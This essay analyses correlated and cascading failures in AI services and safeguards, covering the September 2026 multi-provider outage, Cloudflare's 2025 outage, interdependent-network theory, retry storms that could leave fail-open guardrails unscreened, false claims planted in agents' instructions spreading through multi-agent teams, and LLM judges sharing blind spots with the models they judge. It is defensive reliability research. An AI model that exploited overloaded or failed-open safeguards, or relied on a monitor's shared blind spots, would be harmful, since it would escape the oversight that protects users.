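On the morning of 3 September 2026, US time, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at once. Walker (2026) called this unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*, although each service often has outages by itself. Some people also had trouble with Google's Gemini.

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations and the times of OpenAI's routing error. Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), a Slovenian report, gives the start times for Claude and Gemini, and the status page that WIRED quotes gives those for Grok.

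| Service | Began (UTC) | Ended (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:05 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |
| Gemini | About 14:45, from users' reports | About 15:15 | None; Google's status page showed no incident |

A shared cause is most plausible for Claude and Grok, which failed seven minutes apart. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, apologised to its "impacted compute partners", and its customers include Anthropic, which makes Claude. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, puts the rent for that data centre at $1.25 billion a month. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) reports that Claude's smaller Sonnet model kept answering while the larger Opus returned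 errors. That would fit one group of machines failing, though WIRED noticed brief trouble with Sonnet too.

According to Constantin, SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 after having trouble connecting it to its other data centres. If Grok runs mainly on those other data centres, a fault inside Colossus 1 alone shouldn't have stopped it, so a common cause would have to be something they share with Colossus 1, such as a power supply or a network link. Anthropic hasn't named Memphis as the location of its infrastructure issue. Neither Xinhua nor CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found public confirmation of a common cause.

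OpenAI blamed the ChatGPT outage on a routing error, which it fixed by 15:17. Claude and Grok were still down then, and their users presumably still wanted an alternative, so the outage probably wasn't part of a cascade in which people leaving Claude overloaded ChatGPT. The timing would have allowed one, since ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that in June 2024, when ChatGPT and Claude were down, the search assistant Perplexity ran out of capacity because of a surge in requests. A similar surge might account for ChatGPT's later errors, which OpenAI didn't explain.

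Users switching from ChatGPT would better explain Gemini's reported trouble, which began two minutes after ChatGPT's and ended two minutes before OpenAI's fix. Google did not confirm any trouble, and some of the reports may have come from people who assumed that everything was down.

Coincidence explains some of these overlaps better than others. Suppose each service has one outage a week, at a random time. A Grok outage would start within seven minutes of a given Claude outage about one time in 700. A new ChatGPT outage would start during a window as long as that morning's, 3 hours and 42 minutes, about one time in 45, or roughly once a year. Real outages probably cluster in the US working day, when traffic peaks and engineers make changes, so coincidences should be more common than this. LADbible reported an earlier overlap in April 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot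 had trouble on the same afternoon while Grok seemed to be fine.

The most likely explanation is therefore that the Claude and Grok failures shared a cause and that ChatGPT's routing error was a coincidence. If so, the incident is a warning for anyone who uses one company's model to check another's. A buyer could reasonably have expected Claude and Grok to fail independently, since they come from competitors and have different weights, software and staff, but a lease between the two companies was their coupling factor.

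### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

The cause of Cloudflare's outage is much clearer because the company published a full account the same day. Cloudflare relays traffic for many websites, including many AI services. One of its products gives each request a *bot score*, which estimates whether a person or a program sent it. The machine-learning model that computes the score reads a file listing the traits to consider. Cloudflare sends a new version of this file across its network every few minutes to respond to new kinds of attack.

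Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the file then began to return duplicate rows, and the file grew from its usual 60 or so traits to more than the 200 that the proxy software allowed. Customers' traffic began to fail at 11:28. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare outage analysis November 18 2025* (2025), based on measurements from outside the network, puts the start at about the same time.

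Cloudflare was moving customers from its old proxy to a new one, so the same bad file reached two different programs. The new proxy crashed and returned errors for all traffic that depended on the bot check. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marked it as a bot. Customers who blocked bots therefore turned away many real people, while customers who didn't use the score noticed nothing.

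Whether this counts as a common-cause failure of both proxies depends on the function being considered. Both stopped producing correct bot scores, so the file was a complete common cause for that function, but only the new proxy stopped carrying traffic. Cloudflare's engineers used this difference at 13:05, when they moved two internal services back to the old proxy, which had the same fault but did less damage. An operator who estimates β for a pair of safeguards has to choose the function first. For safety, the relevant function is producing a correct verdict, which neither proxy could do.

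The effect of the old proxy's failure also depended on a default value. The proxy produced a number even when it had no real verdict, and that number happened to mean "bot". If the default had been at the other end of the scale, the same file would have let every bot through, with no errors or complaints to reveal it.

Two other Cloudflare products failed in opposite ways. Its login product for companies' internal applications blocked nearly everyone who wasn't already signed in from reaching them. Its email product kept delivering messages, but with weaker spam detection because it had lost a source of information about senders. Cloudflare observed no critical effect on customers from the weaker detection.

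The outage also involved a coincidence and a cascading failure. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' servers, went down at the same time for an unrelated reason, which led some engineers to suspect an attack. At first the outage came and went because only part of the database had the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad. Engineers took about two hours to identify the file as the cause. They restored most traffic at 14:30 by distributing an older copy. A backlog of login attempts then overwhelmed the control panel until about 15:30.

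Many customers couldn't use that control panel earlier in the outage either, because its login page relied on a Cloudflare check that had failed. The same fault therefore kept them from using it to route traffic away from Cloudflare or to relax a rule that was blocking real users.

### What happened to AI safety checks

These companies' public records of the two events don't show whether AI safeguards kept working. The incident pages for Claude list models, products and times. Cloudflare's report covers bot scores, logins and email, but doesn't mention the proxy it sells that screens prompts with Llama Guard. If the proxy itself was failing, exposure was probably low because prompts wouldn't have reached the model, but this is a guess based on the proxy's design.

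*Is Claude down for you?* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the published list of affected Claude models included both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The two have the same weights but different safeguards, so Mythos should have kept working if only Fable's classifiers had broken. This indirect evidence suggests that the fault was more likely in something they share, such as the machines that run the model. The list also included Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable's classifiers flag a request. A flagged request that morning may therefore have had no model to handle it, and the user would then most likely have seen a harmless error.

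It is still unclear whether the classifier checked all the answers Claude gave during the incident. Anthropic described the problem as "elevated errors", which means that Claude was still answering some people, and a missing check would matter in those conversations. To find out, Anthropic would have to count the answers sent without a verdict from the classifier. Microsoft's Azure service already marks such answers with an error message, so its customers could count them hour by hour and compare the counts with the times of known outages.

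## Models of cascades between interdependent networks

In a cascade the damage keeps growing, whereas a power cut that stops a classifier and its backup does all its damage at once. Physicists have worked out in detail the case of two networks that depend on each other. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) applies that work to AI and argues that cascades are a particular danger when applications in many fields run on *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models that companies build products on. The argument is an analogy, and how far it holds depends on the physicists' assumptions.

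### Two networks that need each other

The motivating example in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) is a power grid and the computer network that controls it. The computers need electricity from the power stations, which need the computers to control them.

Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, attribute the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003 to the coupling between power stations and servers. Their map of the cascade shows a simulation in which each server depends on the nearest power station. One failed station takes down four servers, three more servers lose contact with the rest, and failures pass back and forth until more than half of the system is out. The model does not include load, but the actual blackout began when lines importing power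 from Switzerland failed one after another, each shifting its load to the others.

The model works as follows:

1. Take two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. Each node has random links within its own network and one partner in the other network, and it can't work without that partner.
2. Remove a random share of the nodes in A, together with their partners in B.
3. Find the largest connected cluster in A, meaning the largest group whose members can all reach one another through links. Drop every node outside it.
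4. Drop the partners of those nodes in B.
5. Find the largest connected cluster among what remains of B. Drop the nodes outside it and their partners in A.
6. Repeat until no more nodes drop out.

Let *p* be the share of nodes left after the first removal, *k* the average number of links per node, and *P* the share of all the original nodes still working at the end. In a large random network, the chance that a node has no link to a cluster containing a share *P* of the nodes is e^(−*kP*). For a single network, this gives

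*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))

A node in the pair has to reach the cluster in both networks, so the term in brackets appears twice:

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))²

A single network has a working cluster as long as *p* is above 1/*k*, but a pair needs *p* above 2.4554/*k*. With four links per node, the equations give these results:

| Share of nodes removed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, pair |
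|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 74% | 2% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually as nodes are removed and disappears when 75% of them are gone. The interdependent pair still has 37% of its nodes working after 38% are removed, but it collapses completely when 39% are removed.

The drop is sudden because of the square in the second equation. Suppose 65% of the nodes survived the first removal and the working cluster has shrunk to 5% of all nodes. Each node then has an 18% chance of a link to the cluster. In a single network, 0.65 × 18%, or about 12% of nodes, would belong to the cluster, which is more than 5%, so the cluster would grow. In the pair, a node needs a link in both networks. The chance of that is only 3.3%, so about 2% of nodes would belong, and the cluster shrinks from 5% to 2%, then below 1%,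 then to nothing. Because a small cluster can't survive in a pair, the working share can't decline gradually through 20%, 10% and 5%. With four links per node, it falls from about 31% straight to zero.

The collapse can also take a long time to become visible. Havlin and colleagues show simulations of 128,000-node networks just below the threshold, where the working cluster barely changes over many rounds and then vanishes. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (2025) analyses this plateau and how its length varies with the size of the initial failure. If a real system behaved this way, a few rounds with little change would be poor evidence that the cascade had ended.

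Buldyrev and colleagues found that when two networks depend on each other, networks with hubs, which are nodes with very many links, are more fragile than evenly linked networks with the same average number of links. A single network with a few hubs withstands random failures well. In an interdependent pair, however, a hub may depend on a node in the other network that has only one or two links, and the hub fails when that node is cut off.

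### What makes the collapse gradual

Most real components don't depend entirely on a partner in another network. A server with its own generator, for example, can keep running through a power cut. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, let only a share *d* of the nodes in A depend on B. If *c*ₐ is the chance that a surviving node can reach the main cluster in A, and *c*ᵦ is the chance that its partner can reach the one in B, then

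share of A still working = *p* × *c*ₐ × [1 − *d* × (1 − *c*ᵦ)]

When *d* is 1, the bracket becomes *c*ᵦ, which gives the original model. When *d* is 0, the bracket disappears and A behaves like a single network. As *d* falls from 1 to 0, the collapse changes from sudden to gradual. If the two networks have the same average number of links per node and every node in B depends on A, this happens when about 21% of the nodes in A depend on B. Failures still pass back and forth below that level, but they no longer cause a sudden collapse.

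*Towards designing robust coupled networks* (Schneider, Yazdani and colleagues, 2011) found that about 40% of nodes must be self-sufficient to prevent a sudden collapse if they are chosen at random, but only about 10% if the best-connected nodes are chosen. In an example with four links per node, the pair of networks survived until nearly 45% of nodes were gone when a random 10% were self-sufficient, and until nearly 65% were gone when the best-connected 10% in each network were. On the Italian map, which has 39 servers and 310 power stations, protecting four servers made a clear difference.

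These results come from networks in which any node can link to any other. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) reports that grids in which nodes link only to their neighbours are much more vulnerable. Two such grids collapse suddenly with *any* degree of dependence between them. When every node depends on a partner in the other grid, the pair fails after losing 17% of its nodes, compared with 41% for a single grid. A protection plan that works for one network shape may therefore be inadequate for another.

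In most models with more than two networks, a node needs all of its partners to work, so every added network makes the system weaker. Radicchi and Bianconi (2016), in *Redundant interdependencies boost the robustness of multiplex networks*, assume instead that any one working partner is enough. Even before anything fails, two networks need 2.46 links per node to hold together. Solving Radicchi and Bianconi's equations for three networks gives about 3.1 if a node needs both of its partners, but only about 1.8 if it needs either one. Adding a third network can therefore make the system weaker or stronger, depending on whether its nodes are additional requirements or substitutes for existing partners.

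### Networks that carry load

In these models, a node fails because it is cut off, but power lines usually fail because they are overloaded. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models nodes that pass their load to their neighbours when they reach a limit. A second network can help by absorbing the excess. Raising the share of nodes with a link to the other network from 0.05% to 7.5% reduced the chance of a large cascade in one network by 70%. With still more links, the chance rose again because overloads in the second network spread back through them. The largest cascades across the whole system also grew, so each network's owner could add links that helped that network but hurt the system.

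*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) calculates power flows on a model of Poland's grid with 2,383 nodes. The model adds a communication network that measures overloads and sends stations commands to cut supply or demand before more lines fail. After a random loss of 5% of the nodes, more coupling made the grid more robust, even when power failures could also knock out communication nodes. But in a version where a power node stopped as soon as its communication node failed, more coupling made the grid less robust. Korkali and colleagues consider this version unrealistic because engineers design grids to avoid that dependence.

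The disagreement is largely about what happens to a component when its partner goes down. A power station that keeps generating without instructions is like an AI product that fails open, and a station that shuts down is like a product that fails closed. Korkali and colleagues measured how much of the demand for electricity the grid could still meet, so continuing to run counts as success. For an AI product that has lost its safeguard, continuing to run may be the dangerous outcome. An analysis of AI systems therefore needs to count products that have stopped separately from products that are running without protection.

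*Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (2023) points out that nobody can switch off parts of a country's infrastructure to test these models. The first controlled test used superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. In *Interdependent Superconducting Networks*, Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues (2022) separated two thin superconducting layers with a film that conducts heat but not electricity. When they warmed each layer alone, it lost its superconductivity gradually. When sufficiently large currents ran through both, any spot that stopped superconducting gave off heat, which stopped the spot above or below it from superconducting too, and both layers then failed together abruptly. The layers also had to cool further than before to recover.

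*Multilayer network science* (2025), a review of the field, treats this experiment as a validation of the theory. The experiment shows that mutual dependence can turn a gradual change into an abrupt one in a real material, but not that any particular infrastructure has that kind of dependence. A follow-up, *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems* (2025), suggests that a single layer can change just as abruptly if it produces enough heat. The abruptness therefore comes from feedback, which can also arise within one network.

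### How well AI systems fit the model

The model can represent AI applications as one network and their safeguards as the other. In the original version, each application and its safeguard need each other, and both need to belong to a large connected cluster.

Dependence between AI applications and their safeguards mostly runs one way. A chat assistant depends on its classifier for safety, but the classifier doesn't depend on the assistant. If no safeguard depends on an application, failures pass from the safeguards to the applications once and stop there, without the back-and-forth that makes collapse so severe in the interdependent-network model.

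Some return paths exist. Suppose a company uses AI agents to repair its servers, and the agents may act only when a classifier approves. If the classifier crashes, the agents that would have restarted it can't act. Cloudflare's customers faced a similar loop in November 2025, when the outage locked many of them out of its control panel. Applications can also overload a safeguard by sending it too many requests, which is probably the most common return path.

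The cluster requirement fits guardrails less well. A guardrail needs power, a network connection, its settings and its model, but it doesn't need to reach most other guardrails. If a data centre loses contact with the others, a classifier inside it can still screen the traffic there. The nearest real equivalent is a database that accepts changes only while most of its copies are in contact. A safeguard may depend on such a database, but the database is a single component with a known rule, so predicting when it will stop doesn't require a theory of random networks.

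Without the cluster requirement, the threshold of 2.4554/*k* does not apply to guardrails. The assumption of random links is also wrong, because many applications depend on a few suppliers, which in turn depend on a few cloud providers. These dependencies form a star, or a few overlapping stars, so the damage depends almost entirely on whether the failed component is at the centre.

### A hundred applications, two suppliers and one cloud

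A simple dependency graph suits this structure better. It lists what each component depends on and whether it requires *all* of several things or *any one* of them. The physicists' procedure, without the cluster rule, then finds the effect of a failure by marking the failed component, marking everything whose requirements are no longer met, and repeating the second step until nothing changes.

Suppose there are 100 applications and two guardrail suppliers. North screens 60 of the applications and South screens the other 40. Both suppliers run their classifiers in the same cloud, which also hosts half of each supplier's customers, 50 applications in all. The other 50 run elsewhere. (The example is invented.)

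| What fails | Applications that stop with it | Applications that still work but lose their guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| One application | 1 | 0 |
| South | 0 | 40 |
| North | 0 | 60 |
| The cloud | 50 | 50 |

If the applications in the last column fail closed, they stop too, so a cloud outage stops all 100. If they fail open, the cloud's failure exposes the ones outside it, which their owners may have moved there to make them more reliable.

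The example also shows why random failure is a misleading test. Of the 103 components, 100 are applications whose loss affects nothing else, so a single random failure leaves only about 1.5 applications without a guardrail on average. But the failure of any of the other three components affects between 40 and 60 applications.

The graph makes it easy to test changes. If every application can use either supplier, all of them keep a guardrail when North or South fails alone, but 50 still lose theirs when the cloud fails. If South also moves to another cloud, that number falls to zero.

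That zero assumes South can handle the extra work. When North fails, South has to screen all 100 applications instead of its usual 40. If it has capacity for only 80, it falls behind, requests time out, and the applications send them again. An operator can add capacities to the graph, but predicting what happens next also requires a model of how the applications behave while they wait.

### Retry storms

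A *retry storm* is an overload that clients sustain by repeating requests that have failed or timed out. The repeats slow the service further, which causes more repeats. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) treats it as a common example of a *metastable failure*, in which the effects of a temporary fault persist after the fault is gone.

OpenAI has reported this feedback in two incidents in its own services. In one, a faulty settings change made logins fail, and users' programs kept retrying. The extra traffic slowed the distribution of settings, which delayed recovery in one region. In the other, a brief fault exposed a lack of spare capacity in the system that authorises ChatGPT requests. OpenAI found that retries, caching and routing amplified the overload and prevented a smooth recovery. Some users couldn't log in to ChatGPT, Codex or the developer site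 for up to an hour and 42 minutes.

Retries multiply when a request passes through several services. If each attempt fails with probability *f* and the caller retries up to *n* times, then

average attempts per request = (1 − *f*^(*n*+1)) / (1 − *f*)

With three retries and a failure rate of 30%, a service makes an average of 1.417 attempts for every one it receives. If three services in a row follow this policy, the last one receives up to 1.417³, or about 2.8 times the original traffic. Retries add the most traffic when services are least able to handle it. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) calculates that a failure rate of 50% raises the limit to 6.6 times. If every attempt fails, each service makes four attempts for every one it receives, and the last service gets 4³ = 64 times the original traffic.

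Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, measured how retries affect a language model's recovery from a surge in requests. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one GPU and sent it requests at 60% of its capacity. For 107 seconds they raised the rate to 2.7 times capacity, then returned it to 60% for 12 minutes. Each client gave up on an attempt after two minutes. When clients didn't retry, normal service returned eight or nine minutes after the surge. When they retried up to three times, the model delivered none of the answers requested in the 12 minutes after the surge.

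The model was working at nearly full capacity all that time. Each request turned into four attempts, so a load of 0.6 times capacity became 2.4 times capacity. The program that runs the model completed answers that nobody was waiting for, because it didn't detect that clients had left.

Cancelling abandoned attempts raised delivery to between 13% and 15%, but service didn't recover. The traces suggest this was because each retry joined the back of a queue about two minutes long, so its turn typically came less than half a second before it timed out. The program then cancelled the attempt, and the request went to the back of the queue again. Two larger models also failed to recover while clients retried.

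Two other controls did restore service. A *retry budget* limits retries to a fixed share of new requests, 10% in this experiment. It stopped the overload, but only about half of the requests from the surge got an answer. The other control attaches a retry to the work already under way for the same request, so the retry adds nothing to the queue. Every request got an answer, though nearly half of the answers to requests from the surge came after the two-minute limit. An agent waiting for approval to delete a file could use a late verdict, but a chat product that lets messages through after two seconds could not.

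Zhang and Wang tested prompts of about 12,000 tokens and didn't test a guardrail. If a classifier behaved the same way, a product that fails open would go unscreened for at least 12 minutes after a surge of less than two minutes. A guardrail could be easier to push into this state, because callers usually wait much less than two minutes for its response. In the experiment, service failed to recover only when a surge left a backlog at least about as long as the clients' time limit. With a time limit of two seconds, a backlog of a few seconds might be enough. After a surge of 1.5 times capacity, every model recovered despite the retries.

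Limiting retries won't prevent every such trap. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes the usual classification, in which the feedback either adds work or reduces the capacity to do it. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of reduced capacity in a system serving AI agents. The system caches earlier computation so that it doesn't have to reprocess an agent's whole conversation at every step. When too many agents are active, their conversations no longer fit in the cache, and the system has to process them again from the start. Each agent then takes longer to finish, so more agents are active at once and the cache overflows further.

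Lu and colleagues doubled the arrival rate of new agent sessions for ten minutes. The system acceptably served only 17 of the sessions that began in the following hour, compared with 138 without the surge. The typical wait for a first word rose from 0.2 seconds to about 60 seconds. Before the surge, the part of the system that reads prompts had been running at a twelfth of its capacity, so an operator watching ordinary utilisation figures would have seen no danger. In a related run with a burst of short sessions, ending the leftover sessions restored service within two minutes, but this is a drastic remedy if the sessions belong to agents halfway through a job.

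When many agents switch to a backup provider at once, their retries can overload it. *FailureAtlas* (2026) includes a simulation of 100 agents that switch simultaneously to a provider accepting 15 requests a minute. Even if the agents took turns, the provider would need almost seven minutes to accept one request from each. If every agent retries once a second, they send 6,000 requests a minute, 400 times the limit. *FailureAtlas* recommends random, increasing waits between retries, which Google's authorisation program lacked in June 2025, and a *circuit breaker*, which temporarily stops calls to a failing service.

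When a circuit breaker in front of a guardrail trips, a product that fails open will send every request unscreened until the breaker resets.

### Errors that spread among agents

Agents that work together can also pass on mistakes while every component is running. One agent makes a false claim, another relies on it, and soon the whole group treats it as established. The mistake spreads like an infection, because an agent goes wrong by receiving a false claim rather than by losing something it needs.

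Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They gave the first agent an outdated but plausible notice that a data source had moved, then counted how many agents repeated the claim or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did. Some teams included an agent to review the others' work, but this didn't reliably stop the spread. The error can reach a reviewer too if it reads the same messages as the other agents, because it is then a node in the same network.

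Where an error started mattered as much as it does in the dependency graph. In two frameworks where a supervisor coordinates the workers, an error planted in the supervisor reached all the agents, while an error planted in a worker reached 9.7% of them in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a threshold from the mathematics of epidemics. Let β be the chance that one agent's error passes along a given link in one round (a different quantity from the β of common-cause failures), and let δ be the chance that an agent drops the error in a round. A small error grows at first if

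β × ρ > δ

where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. In a group where everyone reads everyone else's messages, ρ is the number of agents minus one. For groups of this kind, the fitted values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With six agents, the left side is 0.37 × 5 = 1.85, which is 74 times δ. To reverse the inequality, a designer would have to cut links, make agents more sceptical or make them correct themselves far more often.

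The error's near-total spread depended on how Xie and colleagues introduced it. They wrote it into the first agent's standing instructions, which agents are built to trust. When they inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it affected the final result in less than 12% of runs in nearly every setting. The same kind of claim presented as company policy succeeded in at least 85% of runs in five of the frameworks. One agent's mistake will therefore probably persist if it looks official, but may otherwise fade out.

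Other work looks at when later agents correct an error. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) passes answers along chains of two to seven agents and records whether each false claim is corrected, weakened, kept or amplified. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how individual agents respond to errors and combines the results to predict how strongly errors will spread through a team. These predictions are relative, so they can help a designer choose between two arrangements, but they don't give a failure rate.

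Xie and colleagues' remedy is a program that sits between the agents, splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It blocks claims that contradict the confirmed ones and can look up evidence for uncertain ones. It kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs, without changing which agents talk to each other. But the whole team depends on this guardrail. If it went down and messages passed unchecked, errors would spread along the original links as before.

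Removing links avoids that dependency. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes that letting agents debate doesn't consistently produce better answers than simpler methods such as voting. If agents answer separately and then vote, none can pass a false claim to another before the vote. A designer may therefore be able to prevent the cascade without losing much accuracy, although agents that never communicate can still make the same mistake.

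## Why separate safeguards make the same mistakes

Two checks on an AI system can fail together even when both are running and returning results on time, because both results can be wrong. Protections against shared outages, such as a second data centre, don't prevent this.

In the earlier worked example, about 5.1 harmful outputs get through per 1,000 harmful requests, nearly all because the classifier misses them and the rest because it is down. Adding an exact copy of the classifier as a standby covers the outages and lowers the total to 5.0. Running both on every request doesn't lower it further, because the copy misses the same five. A backup that makes the same mistakes as the primary therefore helps only during outages. A second classifier with the same miss rate but independent errors, also checking every request, would cut the total to about 0.26. Most real pairs of checks fall somewhere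 between these two cases.

### An experiment with 27 programs

Software engineers met this problem long before AI safeguards existed. In *N-version programming*, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes the majority answer. This can make the system much more reliable if the teams' programs fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After a program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran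 it on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a trusted reference program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed at once. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led us to expect about 126 such inputs. On two of those 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed.

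Some pairs of programs had failures that overlapped almost completely. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, though not necessarily in the same way. If the two had failed independently, they would most likely have had no failures in common.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, each program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which it could do by measuring the angle they formed. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs.

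The programs were short, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. But inexperience probably isn't the whole explanation, because the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with the others.

High cost kept N-version programming rare. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap, and that people have started experimenting with them. The extra versions improve reliability only if they fail on different inputs.

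### Why independent work leads to shared errors

Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee modelled this idea mathematically in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software* (1985). Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explain how the model works in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001).

Let θ(*x*) be the difficulty of an input *x*, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Suppose two teams work with no contact at all, so that on any given input their programs fail independently. The chance that both fail on *x* is then θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

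P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term on the right is the usual estimate from multiplying the two failure rates. The variance can't be negative, so the true figure is never lower than that estimate, and it equals the estimate only if every input is equally difficult.

The same formula applies to two safeguards that check harmful requests. Suppose 90% of the requests are easy to recognise, and each safeguard misses any one of them with probability 0.01. The other 10% are hard, and each safeguard misses any one of them with probability 0.5.

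miss rate of one checker = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9%

estimate from multiplying = 0.059² = 0.35%

actual rate at which both miss = 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%

The two checkers miss the same request about seven times as often as they would if their misses were independent. If one checker misses a request, there is an 85% chance that the request was hard, so the other checker has a 43% chance of missing it too. Nearly all the requests that get past both checkers are hard, so a third checker helps less than expected. All three miss 1.25% of requests, compared with 0.02% if their misses were independent.

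The checkers in this model share no code, supplier or data centre, and their errors on any single request are independent. An operator could remove all shared equipment and still have correlated misses, because some harmful requests are hard for every checker to recognise.

### When different methods can do better

The model assumes that the same inputs are hard for both teams. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. They considered teams that deliberately use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The chance that both programs fail then becomes

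P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the *covariance*, which is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that B, like A, finds 10% of the harmful requests hard, but not necessarily the same 10%. Each checker still misses 5.9%, and the joint miss rate depends on the overlap:

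| Share of A's hard requests that are also hard for B | Requests that both miss |
|---|---|
| All | 2.5% |
| Half | 1.3% |
| One in ten, as chance would produce | 0.35% |
| None | 0.11% |

Most of the benefit comes from reducing the overlap, even if it never falls to the chance level. It is much harder to justify a claim that the overlap is below chance. Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance for Knight and Leveson's data and found it positive. They found a negative value in another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call that case contrived, and in 2001 they saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

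### Language models that agree on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models from competing companies choose the same wrong answer. It used results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions.

On the first leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement was only about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same developer on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, so most of it was also present between models from different companies. When one Google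 model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same answer more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make the leaderboard count a correct answer from two good models as a shared error. Such mistakes seem unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Kim and colleagues also found it when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task scored against human ratings.

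These percentages don't directly give a miss rate for guardrails. A guardrail usually returns only allow or block, so two guardrails that are wrong about the same request always give the same wrong verdict. How often both are wrong matters more for guardrails. Agreement on a specific wrong answer matters more when an operator treats agreement between models as a sign that they are right.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several of its 15 models missed a legal question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Weak models on the panel probably account for part of the shortfall. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found the same problem in medicine.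 All three members of a panel sometimes gave the same incorrect answer with high confidence, which would give a doctor who saw the matching answers no reason to doubt them.

### Judges that resemble what they judge

A model that checks another model's work can also share that model's misconceptions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity to study this. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

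similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they agree completely. For example, two yes-or-no checkers that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of cases by chance (81% both right, 1% both wrong). If they agree on 91%, that is 9 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every possible answer.

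Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 other models' written answers to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since accurate models resemble one another. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions with known answers (51% against 41%).

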